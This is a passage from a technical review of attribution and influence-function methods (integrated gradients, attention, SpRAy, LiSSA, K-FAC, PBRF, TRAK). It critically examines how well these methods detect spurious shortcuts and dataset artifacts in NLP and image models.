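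Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Other choices can also be reasonable. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the line. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging their effects over both orders gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance.

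### Baselines, steps and outputs

The usual baseline for text is an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that zero is a natural choice because training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero. Other options include the average embedding and the embedding of [MASK], the token BERT uses to hide words during pretraining. The scores depend on this choice because they account for the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the baseline. A token whose embedding is identical to the baseline always scores 0, even if the model depends on it.

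A computer approximates the integral with an average over m points on the line. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, so a zero baseline gives gradient times input again. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. If the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(b), as completeness requires, the researcher should use more points.

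The output to explain can be a probability or a logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. If p is the probability and f the logit in a two-label model, then

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇f

Computing gradients from the probability p instead of the logit multiplies them by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change how gradient norm or gradient times input ranks the tokens within that text. It does affect sums over a corpus. The factor is 0.25 for a text on which the model is undecided and about 0.001 for one on which it is 99.9% sure, so the uncertain text counts about 250 times as much if their logit gradients are equal. For integrated gradients, the factor also varies along the line from the baseline to the input, which can change the ranking within a single text. This agrees with tests by Bastings and colleagues, in which choosing between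 logits and probabilities made a clear difference only for integrated gradients.

Attribution methods can disagree completely. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from the gradient norm, a middling score from integrated gradients and the lowest from gradient times input. Someone who suspects that the model relies on actors' names could not tell whether this review supports the suspicion. Tests with planted shortcuts, covered later, show that the most accurate method for one type of model can be among the worst for another.

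### Attention weights

Attention weights take less extra computation because the model already calculates them. To update the vector for a token, BERT takes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens in the text. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model calculates them afresh for each text. The standard version of BERT does this in 12 layers, with 12 sets of weights (called heads) in each. A high weight doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered.

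*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain predictions, using a BiLSTM, an older type of network, with a single attention layer on top. On IMDB, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Very different weights could also produce the same prediction. For one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01.

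Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second experiment. The weights were trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing them by hand, separately for each review, does not yield a model that training would produce. They instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention weights. They then used each set of weights in a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter. On one of the four datasets, however, the alternative weights worked just as well.

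An attention weight also applies to a position rather than a word, and in a BiLSTM the vector at each position contains information about the surrounding words. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that does not mix positions, the correlation on IMDB rose to about 0.65. BERT mixes positions in every layer, so attention weights in its last layer may not reliably show how important the original words are.

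Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, see no compelling reason to use attention for finding important input words when gradient methods exist for that purpose. More recent work mostly supports this view. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important to the model. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines attention weights with the length and direction of the vectors they multiply. For every model and dataset compared, this predicted better than raw attention which tokens were essential to the language model.

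### From scored texts to a list of words

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) ranks the words in a whole corpus, using attention by default. Its procedure for a BERT-based sentiment classifier is as follows.

1. Run the classifier on every text and record the probability of the label it predicts.
2. Score each token by the attention it gets, in the last layer, from a special token at the start of the text. The classifier bases its answer on that token's final vector. Average over the heads.
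3. Multiply the score by the predicted probability, and make it negative if the predicted label is negative.
4. Average the scores of each word over the corpus, which gives ā.
5. Divide ā by the sum of these averages over the vocabulary, and take the logarithm.
6. Subtract a penalty for rare words, λ / log(1 + c), where c is the number of times the word occurs.

Suppose a word gets an attention weight of 0.2 in each of four reviews, and the model predicts "positive" for three of them and "negative" for one, always with a probability of 0.9. The scores are 0.18 three times and −0.18 once, so the average is 0.09. A word that is equally common in both kinds of review has an average near 0, however much attention it gets.

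The sign comes from the prediction for the whole text, so "dull" gets a positive score if a reviewer calls one scene dull in an otherwise glowing review. The logarithm is a bigger problem, because words that occur mainly in negative reviews have a negative average, and a negative number has no logarithm. Wang and colleagues give no rule for this case in their main text. The top words they report for SST-2 include "terrific", "impeccable" and "heartfelt", and those for Yelp include "Awesome" and "Excellent". Neither list contains "terrible" or "awful", so the method may be missing half of the words it should find. Running it once for each label would be an easy fix.

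Step 4 is also ambiguous, because the algorithm divides a word's summed score by the number of times the word occurs, while the formula in the text divides it by the total number of tokens. Dividing by total tokens would rank words by their summed score and so favor common words, much as local mutual information does. The penalty in step 6 makes more sense with a true average, because a rare word can get a high average by luck.

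The penalty works almost like a minimum frequency. With natural logarithms and λ = 8, one of the values Wang and colleagues tried, it is 11.5 for a word that occurs once, 1.7 for one that occurs 100 times and 1.2 for one that occurs 1,000 times. Because the scores are logarithms, the word that occurs once would need an average about 18,000 times as high to tie with the word that occurs 100 times. The word that occurs 100 times would need an average less than twice as high to tie with the one that occurs 1,000 times. Wang and colleagues say the method is not very sensitive to λ, but the top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlapped by only 56%.

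Human annotators judged the final lists about equally good when integrated gradients replaced attention. The choice of score may therefore matter less for a corpus-level list than for explaining a single text, perhaps because some of the errors average out.

Most of the top-scoring words for SST-2 and Yelp are words a sentiment model should use. The Amazon kitchen reviews are an exception, with "utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" near the top. A model that has learned its task should give legitimate words high scores, since a high score is evidence that the model uses a word, not that the word is an artifact. The more competent the model, the more legitimate words a researcher has to read through before finding an artifact. Wang and colleagues filter their list in two further steps, which a later section describes.

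### Comparing scores with word counts

Words that are associated with a label in the training data and also get high attribution scores from the model are better candidates for artifacts than words found by either method alone. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, compared the two methods for BERT on MNLI and on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. They ranked the words for each label by local mutual information, then ran integrated gradients on every training example and checked whether the highest-scoring word was in the top 5% of the ranking.

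The word with the highest attribution score was in the head in 25.3% of MNLI examples and 10.8% of FEVER examples. At least one of the top three words was in the head in 66.0% of MNLI examples and 31.4% of FEVER examples. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely too much on such words. But the head consists largely of function words, punctuation, numbers and negations, which make up a large part of any English text. A word chosen at random would therefore often be in the head too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether 25.3% is high or low.

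Their finding that the highest-scoring word was usually in the hypothesis rather than the premise is more convincing. This was true of 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs. MNLI's hypotheses tend to be shorter than its premises, so a word chosen at random would be more likely to come from the premise. The result fits what is known about artifacts in hypotheses, but it does not mean that the model ignores the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger showed by editing premises.

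To compute the scores, Du and colleagues added a small network on top of BERT and ran integrated gradients only on that network, whose inputs are BERT's output vectors. As with attention in the last layer, the vector at the position of "not" already contains information from the rest of the pair, including the premise, so some of the credit given to hypothesis words may belong to other words in the pair.

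Du and colleagues also used the scores to rate how suspect each training example was. They rated an example as more suspect if one of its two highest-scoring words was in the head, and if its scores after the first pass through the data resembled those at the end of training. Retraining with less confident target labels for suspect examples raised accuracy on HANS from 52.2% to 58.0%. Assigning the suspicion levels at random still raised it to 55.3%, so about half of the gain did not depend on attribution. On the harder part of MNLI, the attribution-based levels raised accuracy while the random ones lowered it, which is better evidence that the scores carry useful information.

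Attribution can also show which features a model uses once known clues are removed. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (2023) studies classifiers that distinguish translated texts from original ones, where a text's topic can reveal its label. It groups the texts by topic without using the labels, then measures how well the groups match the labels. This gives an upper bound on how much unknown topic clues could help the classifier. With the known clues masked, integrated gradients indicated that BERT relied on features closer to genuine signs of translation.

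### Clustering whole heatmaps

A word that matters only in certain contexts can have a low average score. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times and scores 0.5 in the 20 cases where it decides the prediction and 0.01 in the rest. Its average is about 0.02, so it ranks below a word that always scores 0.03. Ratings in IMDB reviews are a realistic example. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that BERT largely ignores the rest of a review that contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". But "out" and "of" occur in nearly every review, usually without affecting the prediction, and "3" need not refer to a rating.

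One way to keep such patterns is to group the explanations before summarizing them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this for images with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) They first computed a heatmap for each image, which gives every pixel a score. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

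R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. The method then shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small size and clusters them by similarity. The clustering algorithm computes eigenvalues as part of its work, and large gaps between successive eigenvalues indicate well-separated clusters. A person then looks at examples from each cluster.

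They applied this to a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photos. For horses, they found four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it relied on a source tag in the corner of the photo. About a fifth of the horse photos had this tag, and nobody had noticed it before. Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

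Individual heatmaps had already revealed that tag, so a second discovery makes a better case for clustering. A neural network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added at the edges of photos to make them square. This padding was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

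*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes and over a million images. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) splits each heatmap into several parts, since a model may use both a tag and a horse in the same photo. One part separated affected images from unaffected ones with an AUROC of 0.909, meaning a random affected image scored higher than a random unaffected one 90.9% of the time.

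It is not obvious how to apply this to text. The tag and the padding were easy to cluster because they stay in the same place. The tag produced two clusters, one for portrait photos and one for landscape, because its position differs between them. A word like "nobody" can be anywhere in a sentence, so a researcher would have to line up the scores by word or meaning instead of position.

Clustering also has limits when applied to images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label groups of images for methods that correct a model, and found that it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. Someone still has to judge whether each cluster reflects an artifact.

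The choice of examples matters too. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) considers a user who gets the horse classifier from someone else and has no photos with a tag. The heatmaps all look fine, so the flaw stays hidden until a tagged photo arrives. Running attribution on the original training data avoids this, if the data are available.

### Relations between words

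People still have to infer the rule behind an average or a cluster of highlights. Suppose a model predicts entailment whenever the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The highlights fall on "actor" and "judge" in one pair and on "dog" and "park" in the next, so averaging over a corpus spreads the evidence across the entire vocabulary, and no single word stands out. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts, and they recommend these methods only for shortcuts that consist of particular words.

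The difficulty is partly mathematical. Let x₁ be 1 if a word is in the premise and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be the same for the hypothesis. The model f = x₁x₂ outputs 1 only when the word is in both sentences, while g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 adds ½ for each sentence that contains it. When both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½ in both models. The scores correctly add up to 1, but they cannot be used to distinguish a match between two words from two separate clues. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their method does not address interactions.

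### Models that write text

A classifier gives one answer per text, while a chatbot generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores for such models mean little until the researcher has specified what the scores explain, including the output, the exact quantity to explain, which parts of the input can receive a score and what stays fixed.

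Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as it answered 120 short factual questions. On average, 29% of the total score (ignoring signs) went to words the model had already written in its answer, 25% to the question and 10% to the general instructions. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially one at the start. Summing these scores over a corpus without restricting them to the question would produce a list full of formatting tokens and the model's own words.

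High scores on the words a model has already written are easy to misread, even though those words do help to predict the next one. If a model invents a fact in a summary and the highest scores are on the preceding words of the summary, the source document may still have played a part. When Nguyen held the model's earlier words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Switching between the logit, the probability and its logarithm changed the rankings by at least as much, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

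The completeness check can also fail in these models. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small sub-networks. The selection can change abruptly on the path from the baseline to the input, causing a jump in the output that the gradients do not capture. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should add up to was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not fix the problem. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the gap to 17% at 200 steps.

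The rankings were still useful. For 91% of the words the model had written, removing tokens in order of their scores lowered its output faster than removing them in random order. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did on this test, so discarding every set of scores that failed to add up would throw out many good ones.

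## Influence functions and the training examples behind a prediction

Attribution scores identify the words in an input that a model seems to rely on, but not where it learned to rely on them. Influence functions rank the training examples by how much each one affected a given prediction. If a model wrongly predicts contradiction for a sentence containing "nobody", most of the top-ranked examples may also contain "nobody", and a researcher reading them could notice the pattern without having suspected it. Whole examples can also share a sentence structure or a high word overlap, which a researcher couldn't see from any single word.

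The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for each of 10,000 examples means training 10,000 more models. An influence function estimates the change in the prediction from the original model, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets and linear models. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

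### The influence formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on example z. Training on n examples finds the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ)

Now give one example z slightly more weight by adding εL(z, θ) to this average. The minimum moves to new weights θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

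H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Putting extra weight on z moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z. The inverse Hessian makes this change larger in directions where the average loss is flat, because moving in those directions raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

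The last step carries the change in the weights over to a test example, using the chain rule:

dL(z_test, θ̂)/dε = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each training example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. The predicted change in the test loss is therefore

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If this is positive, z was helpful, since deleting it would raise the test loss. If it is negative, z was harmful.

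### A worked example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ with squared-error loss (θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 2(4 − 10) = −12, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2. If ε is the extra weight given to the loss on 10, then dθ/dε = 12/2 = 6. Deleting the 10 corresponds to ε = −¼, so it should move θ by −¼ × 6 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the exact change is −2.

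The formula underestimates the change because it approximates a curved response with a straight line. With extra weight ε on the 10, the exact minimum is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which is 2 when ε is −¼. For a mean, the predicted change is always (n − 1)/n of the exact change, so the error is large with four examples and negligible with 10,000.

Errors can grow when the formula is used to estimate the change in a test loss from the change in θ. For a test value of 1, the loss is 9, and the formula predicts that deleting the 10 will lower it by 9, but it falls by 8. For a test value of 3, the loss is 1 and the predicted fall is 3, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative. The loss stays at 1 because θ moves from 4 to 2, and both are one away from 3.

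Influence scores can also be small for examples that resemble many others, which is a bigger problem for finding artifacts. Suppose instead that the training data contain 1, 2, 3 and ten copies of 10, so that the mean is about 8.15. According to the formula, deleting one of the 10s should change the mean by only −0.14, and deleting the 1 should change it by +0.55. The 1, the 2 and the 3 all rank above every 10, although the 10s together make the mean so high. The individual influences of the 10s add up to −1.4, but deleting all ten would change the mean by −6.2. An artifact usually recurs in hundreds of training examples, so each example the model learned it from may have little influence, and exceptions to the pattern may rank higher.

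### A pattern that rests on four examples

Influence functions do better when a pattern depends on a handful of examples. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would soon be readmitted to the hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who were not readmitted, leaving three who were and one who was not. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

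The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and calculated every training example's influence on that prediction. The four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A variant of the formula that estimates the effect of changing a training input, instead of deleting it, also indicated that the "child" feature contributed substantially.

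The search found the planted shortcut, but the task was easy because only four examples carried the pattern, the researchers started from a prediction they knew to be wrong, and logistic regression satisfies the assumptions behind the influence function formula.

Logistic regression also makes it easier to see which examples get high scores. With two labels, the size of a training example's influence depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong label on the test example, the same probability for the training example, and how similar the two inputs are after weighting by the inverse Hessian. If the model gets one training example right with 60% confidence and another with 99%, the first has 40 times the influence of the second, other things being equal. This is another reason to expect artifacts to be hard to find, because examples that fit a shortcut are easy for the model and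 so have a low loss.

### Approximations for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Their loss is flat in some directions and curves downward in others, so the Hessian may have no inverse, and researchers tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero. The Hessian is also too big to store. The standard BERT model has about 110 million weights, so its Hessian has about 12 quadrillion entries.

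*Damping* addresses the curvature problem by replacing H with H + λI, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, a curvature of −0.005 becomes +0.005. In a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the inverse falls from 10,000 to 99. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their current values, so a large λ makes the scores more stable but takes them further from what retraining would produce.

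*Iterative estimation* avoids storing the Hessian. The formula only needs the product H⁻¹v, where v is the gradient on the test example, and repeating the following step brings r closer and closer to that product, provided that the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1:

r ← v + r − Hr

For a single weight with curvature 0.5 and v = 1, r takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. Computing Hr takes about as long as computing a gradient and doesn't require the full matrix. Koh and Liang used a version now known as LiSSA, which estimates Hr from a single random training example at each step. The final r is the same for every training example, so each test input needs one such calculation, followed by one gradient per training example.

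Koh and Liang used influence functions with damping to predict how deleting individual training examples would change the loss of a small image classifier with 2,616 weights. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by continuing to train the existing model without each example, rather than retraining from scratch.

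A third approach is to restrict the calculation to the last layer or layers. If only the output layer is trainable, the model is a logistic regression on fixed features, and its loss is convex. Koh and Liang did this with a large image classifier for dogs and fish. However, the scores then omit any effect the training examples would have had on the earlier layers.

*Gradient similarity* requires the least computation of the options. It drops the Hessian and compares the gradient on the test example with the gradient on each training example. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) lists two well-known methods of this type, TracIn and LESS. TracIn adds up these comparisons across several versions of the model saved during training. Koh and Liang found that dropping the Hessian changed the results for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, because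 every training image of a 7 then seemed to help the model recognize a test image of a 7. Including the Hessian showed that many of those images were harmful, because the model treated them as dissimilar to the test image and they made it less likely to classify that image as a 7.

### Word overlap and influence in BERT

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on BERT and proposed a way to measure artifacts with them. They fine-tuned only the last four of BERT's 12 layers and the output layer, using 10,000 examples per task. One model classified the sentiment of SST-2 sentences with 89.6% accuracy. The other classified MNLI sentence pairs with 84.6% accuracy, after the researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". Even with these limits, scoring all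 the training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on one GPU.

They first checked whether the scores predict what happens after retraining. For each test input, they removed 10% of the training examples, retrained the model and measured the change in its confidence in its original prediction. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
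|---|---|---|
| Most supporting 10% | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most opposing 10% | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| 10% with scores closest to zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random 10% | −1.67% | +0.13% |

The result is clear for supporting examples. It is much less clear for opposing examples in the inference task, because the margins of error are 1.44 on +2.01% and 0.97 on +1.01%. Han and colleagues also removed 1,000 examples at a time, so the check doesn't show that the order within the top 1,000 is right. They also didn't try removing the 1,000 examples most similar to the test input, which might have lowered the model's confidence just as much.

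They then looked for word overlap, the artifact that McCoy and colleagues had built HANS to test. In one HANS pair, "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model gets it right. The training examples that most supported this prediction included one whose premise and hypothesis both read "Because you're having fun", and another that paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". The examples that most opposed the prediction also had high word overlap. The quoted training examples have nothing to do with managers or the passive voice, so the model may have given the right answer because the two HANS sentences share their words.

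To quantify this, Han and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve for each test input:

overlap ≈ a·s² + b·s + c

Here s is a training example's influence score in standard deviations, and overlap is the rate at which its premise and hypothesis share words. If overlap is high among both strongly supporting and strongly opposing examples, the curve is U-shaped and a is positive. If overlap is unrelated to influence, a should be close to zero.

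The average a was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that the model classified as entailment and 0.00330 for those it classified as non-entailment. For 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, it was 0.00065. If overlap runs from 0 to 1 and we ignore the linear term, a training example with a score of 10 standard deviations would have about 33 percentage points more overlap than one with a score of zero for HANS pairs, but only 6.5 points more for MNLI pairs. Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on overlap for natural examples and still detects overlap in HANS pairs that it classifies as non-entailment.

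Another possible explanation is that influence functions simply tend to favor training examples that resemble the test input. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, so influence functions would find high-overlap examples for HANS and fewer for ordinary pairs, whether or not overlap decides the prediction. That would also explain why a was almost identical for the two predictions.

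Han and colleagues also took the HANS pairs labeled entailment and negated the hypotheses, so that "the lawyers saw the professor" became "the lawyers did not see the professor". The average a for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the a for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027, so negation went from rare among the influential examples to slightly more common. They take this to mean that two artifacts were competing. But negating a hypothesis also reduces its overlap with the premise, which doesn't contain "did", "not" or "see". Only four of the seven words still match, so the drop in the a for overlap could again come from resemblance.

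They acknowledge that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is "necessary" but not "sufficient" for concluding that the model used it. Even "necessary" may be too strong, given how low the repeated 10s ranked in the worked example. They also tested artifacts they already suspected. The curve requires a number for each training example, such as its overlap, so someone has to think of the feature first.

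Han and colleagues also compared influence with attribution, using gradient times input. For sentiment, training examples that contained the test input's highest-scoring word tended to be more influential, but for natural language inference they tended to be less influential. This is consistent with attribution scores handling relations between words poorly, but it doesn't establish that the influence scores were right.

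### Do the scores match retraining?

A correlation of 0.86 on a tiny network left open whether influence functions work for larger ones. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with the results of retraining, both for a range of image classifiers and for networks trained on Iris, a very small flower dataset. For a small network on Iris, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Basu and colleagues could compute the exact Hessian for these networks, so the iterative approximation does not explain the low correlations.

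The results for larger networks depended on the network, the dataset and the test example. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, several deep networks reached about 0.6. For one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It was also much lower for training examples with modest scores than for those ranked highest.

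On ImageNet, both correlations were below 0.15, but this is weak evidence about influence functions. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without deleting anything, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. Changes like this can easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million training images. They suggest measuring the effect of groups of examples instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examines the fragility experiments, looking at the metrics and procedures used for validation.

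Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that the scores often disagree with retraining, but argue that retraining is the wrong standard. They identify five differences between the two:

1. Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula describes small changes to the existing ones.
2. Damping keeps the weights close to their current values.
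3. If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula follows a straight line instead of a curve.
5. The inverse Hessian is inexact.

The first three factors accounted for most of the disagreement on every task, including one with a small language model, for which stopping early mattered most. Bae and colleagues regard these three as differences in the question being asked, and only the last two as errors.

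They call the question that the formula does answer the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. Starting from the current weights θ_s, it finds the weights θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ D(f_θ(x_i), f_θs(x_i)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new prediction is from the old one. The first term therefore penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalizes movement of the weights. Together, they make the PBRF the model that results from forgetting the example z while changing as little else as possible.

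Influence scores match the PBRF much better than they match retraining. For a simple network on MNIST, their rank correlation was 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with continued training and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. For LeNet, an older image network, the correlation with the PBRF was weaker, at 0.52. Bae and colleagues deleted random examples, while Basu and colleagues mostly looked at the most influential ones, which probably explains part of the gap between their results for retraining.

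The PBRF has become the usual justification for applying influence functions to large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a remedy for the poor performance of the original version. It is less suited to finding artifacts, however, because deleting one sentence with "nobody" while preserving the predictions on all the others will hardly affect the model's reliance on the word. The researcher wants to know whether the model would have learned the shortcut without any of those sentences, and that requires deleting them together and retraining. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rises sharply as more examples are deleted, so the formula is least accurate for the large deletions that matter most in a search for artifacts.

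In this literature, "fragile" can also mean that influence scores are sensitive to small changes in the test input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) calculates that, for a simple network, this sensitivity increases with the number of input dimensions. Experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that text has a similar problem. In the inference task, deleting a word with a middling attribution score replaced about a fifth of the ten most influential training examples, and deleting the highest-scoring word replaced more than half.

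### Influence in large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence functions to large language models, using them to estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It replaced the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, which leaves out the network's curvature and so never has negative curvature for standard losses.

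Even this matrix is too big, so K-FAC approximates it further. It treats each layer separately and represents the layer's curvature as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 350 billion entries. The two small matrices have about 1.2 million entries in total, and inverting them separately is enough to invert the product.

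Retraining a large model once for each deleted example is impractical, so researchers have looked for other tests. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on all their text and another on the same text minus every sentence they could find with a particular pattern, such as a reflexive like "himself". They then picked test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second didn't, which is evidence that the first model had learned the pattern from the removed sentences. For these test sentences, they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. The models were versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

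The best hit rate on that check was 86% for phrases like "there are few", about 51% for two other grammatical patterns, and 30% for reflexives. For facts such as the capital of a country, where a hit had to mention both the country and the capital, the best hit rates were 35% on one body of text and 26% on another. K-FAC did best on grammar, a method called TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

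Most of the misses in the grammar tests were still related to the pattern. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Sindlinger and colleagues got these hit rates by computing each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and subtracting its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "the boy hurt herself". The subtraction cancels out whatever the two test sentences have in common. Without it, the ranking was still adequate for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but not for the other two. Someone searching for an unknown artifact can't use this method, because writing the second sentence requires knowing which feature to change.

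Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied the effect of repetition. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were right. The score for a more refined version of K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

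They traced part of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log [p / (1 − p)])

The left side is the gradient of the usual loss. It approaches zero as p approaches 1, so tokens that the model has learned well contribute little, just as in logistic regression. Yu and colleagues removed the factor of 1 − p by using the gradient on the right. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of the average over all tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, the first change alone raised the share of correct documents found by gradient similarity from 1% to 35%, the second alone raised it to 30%, and both together raised it to 100%.

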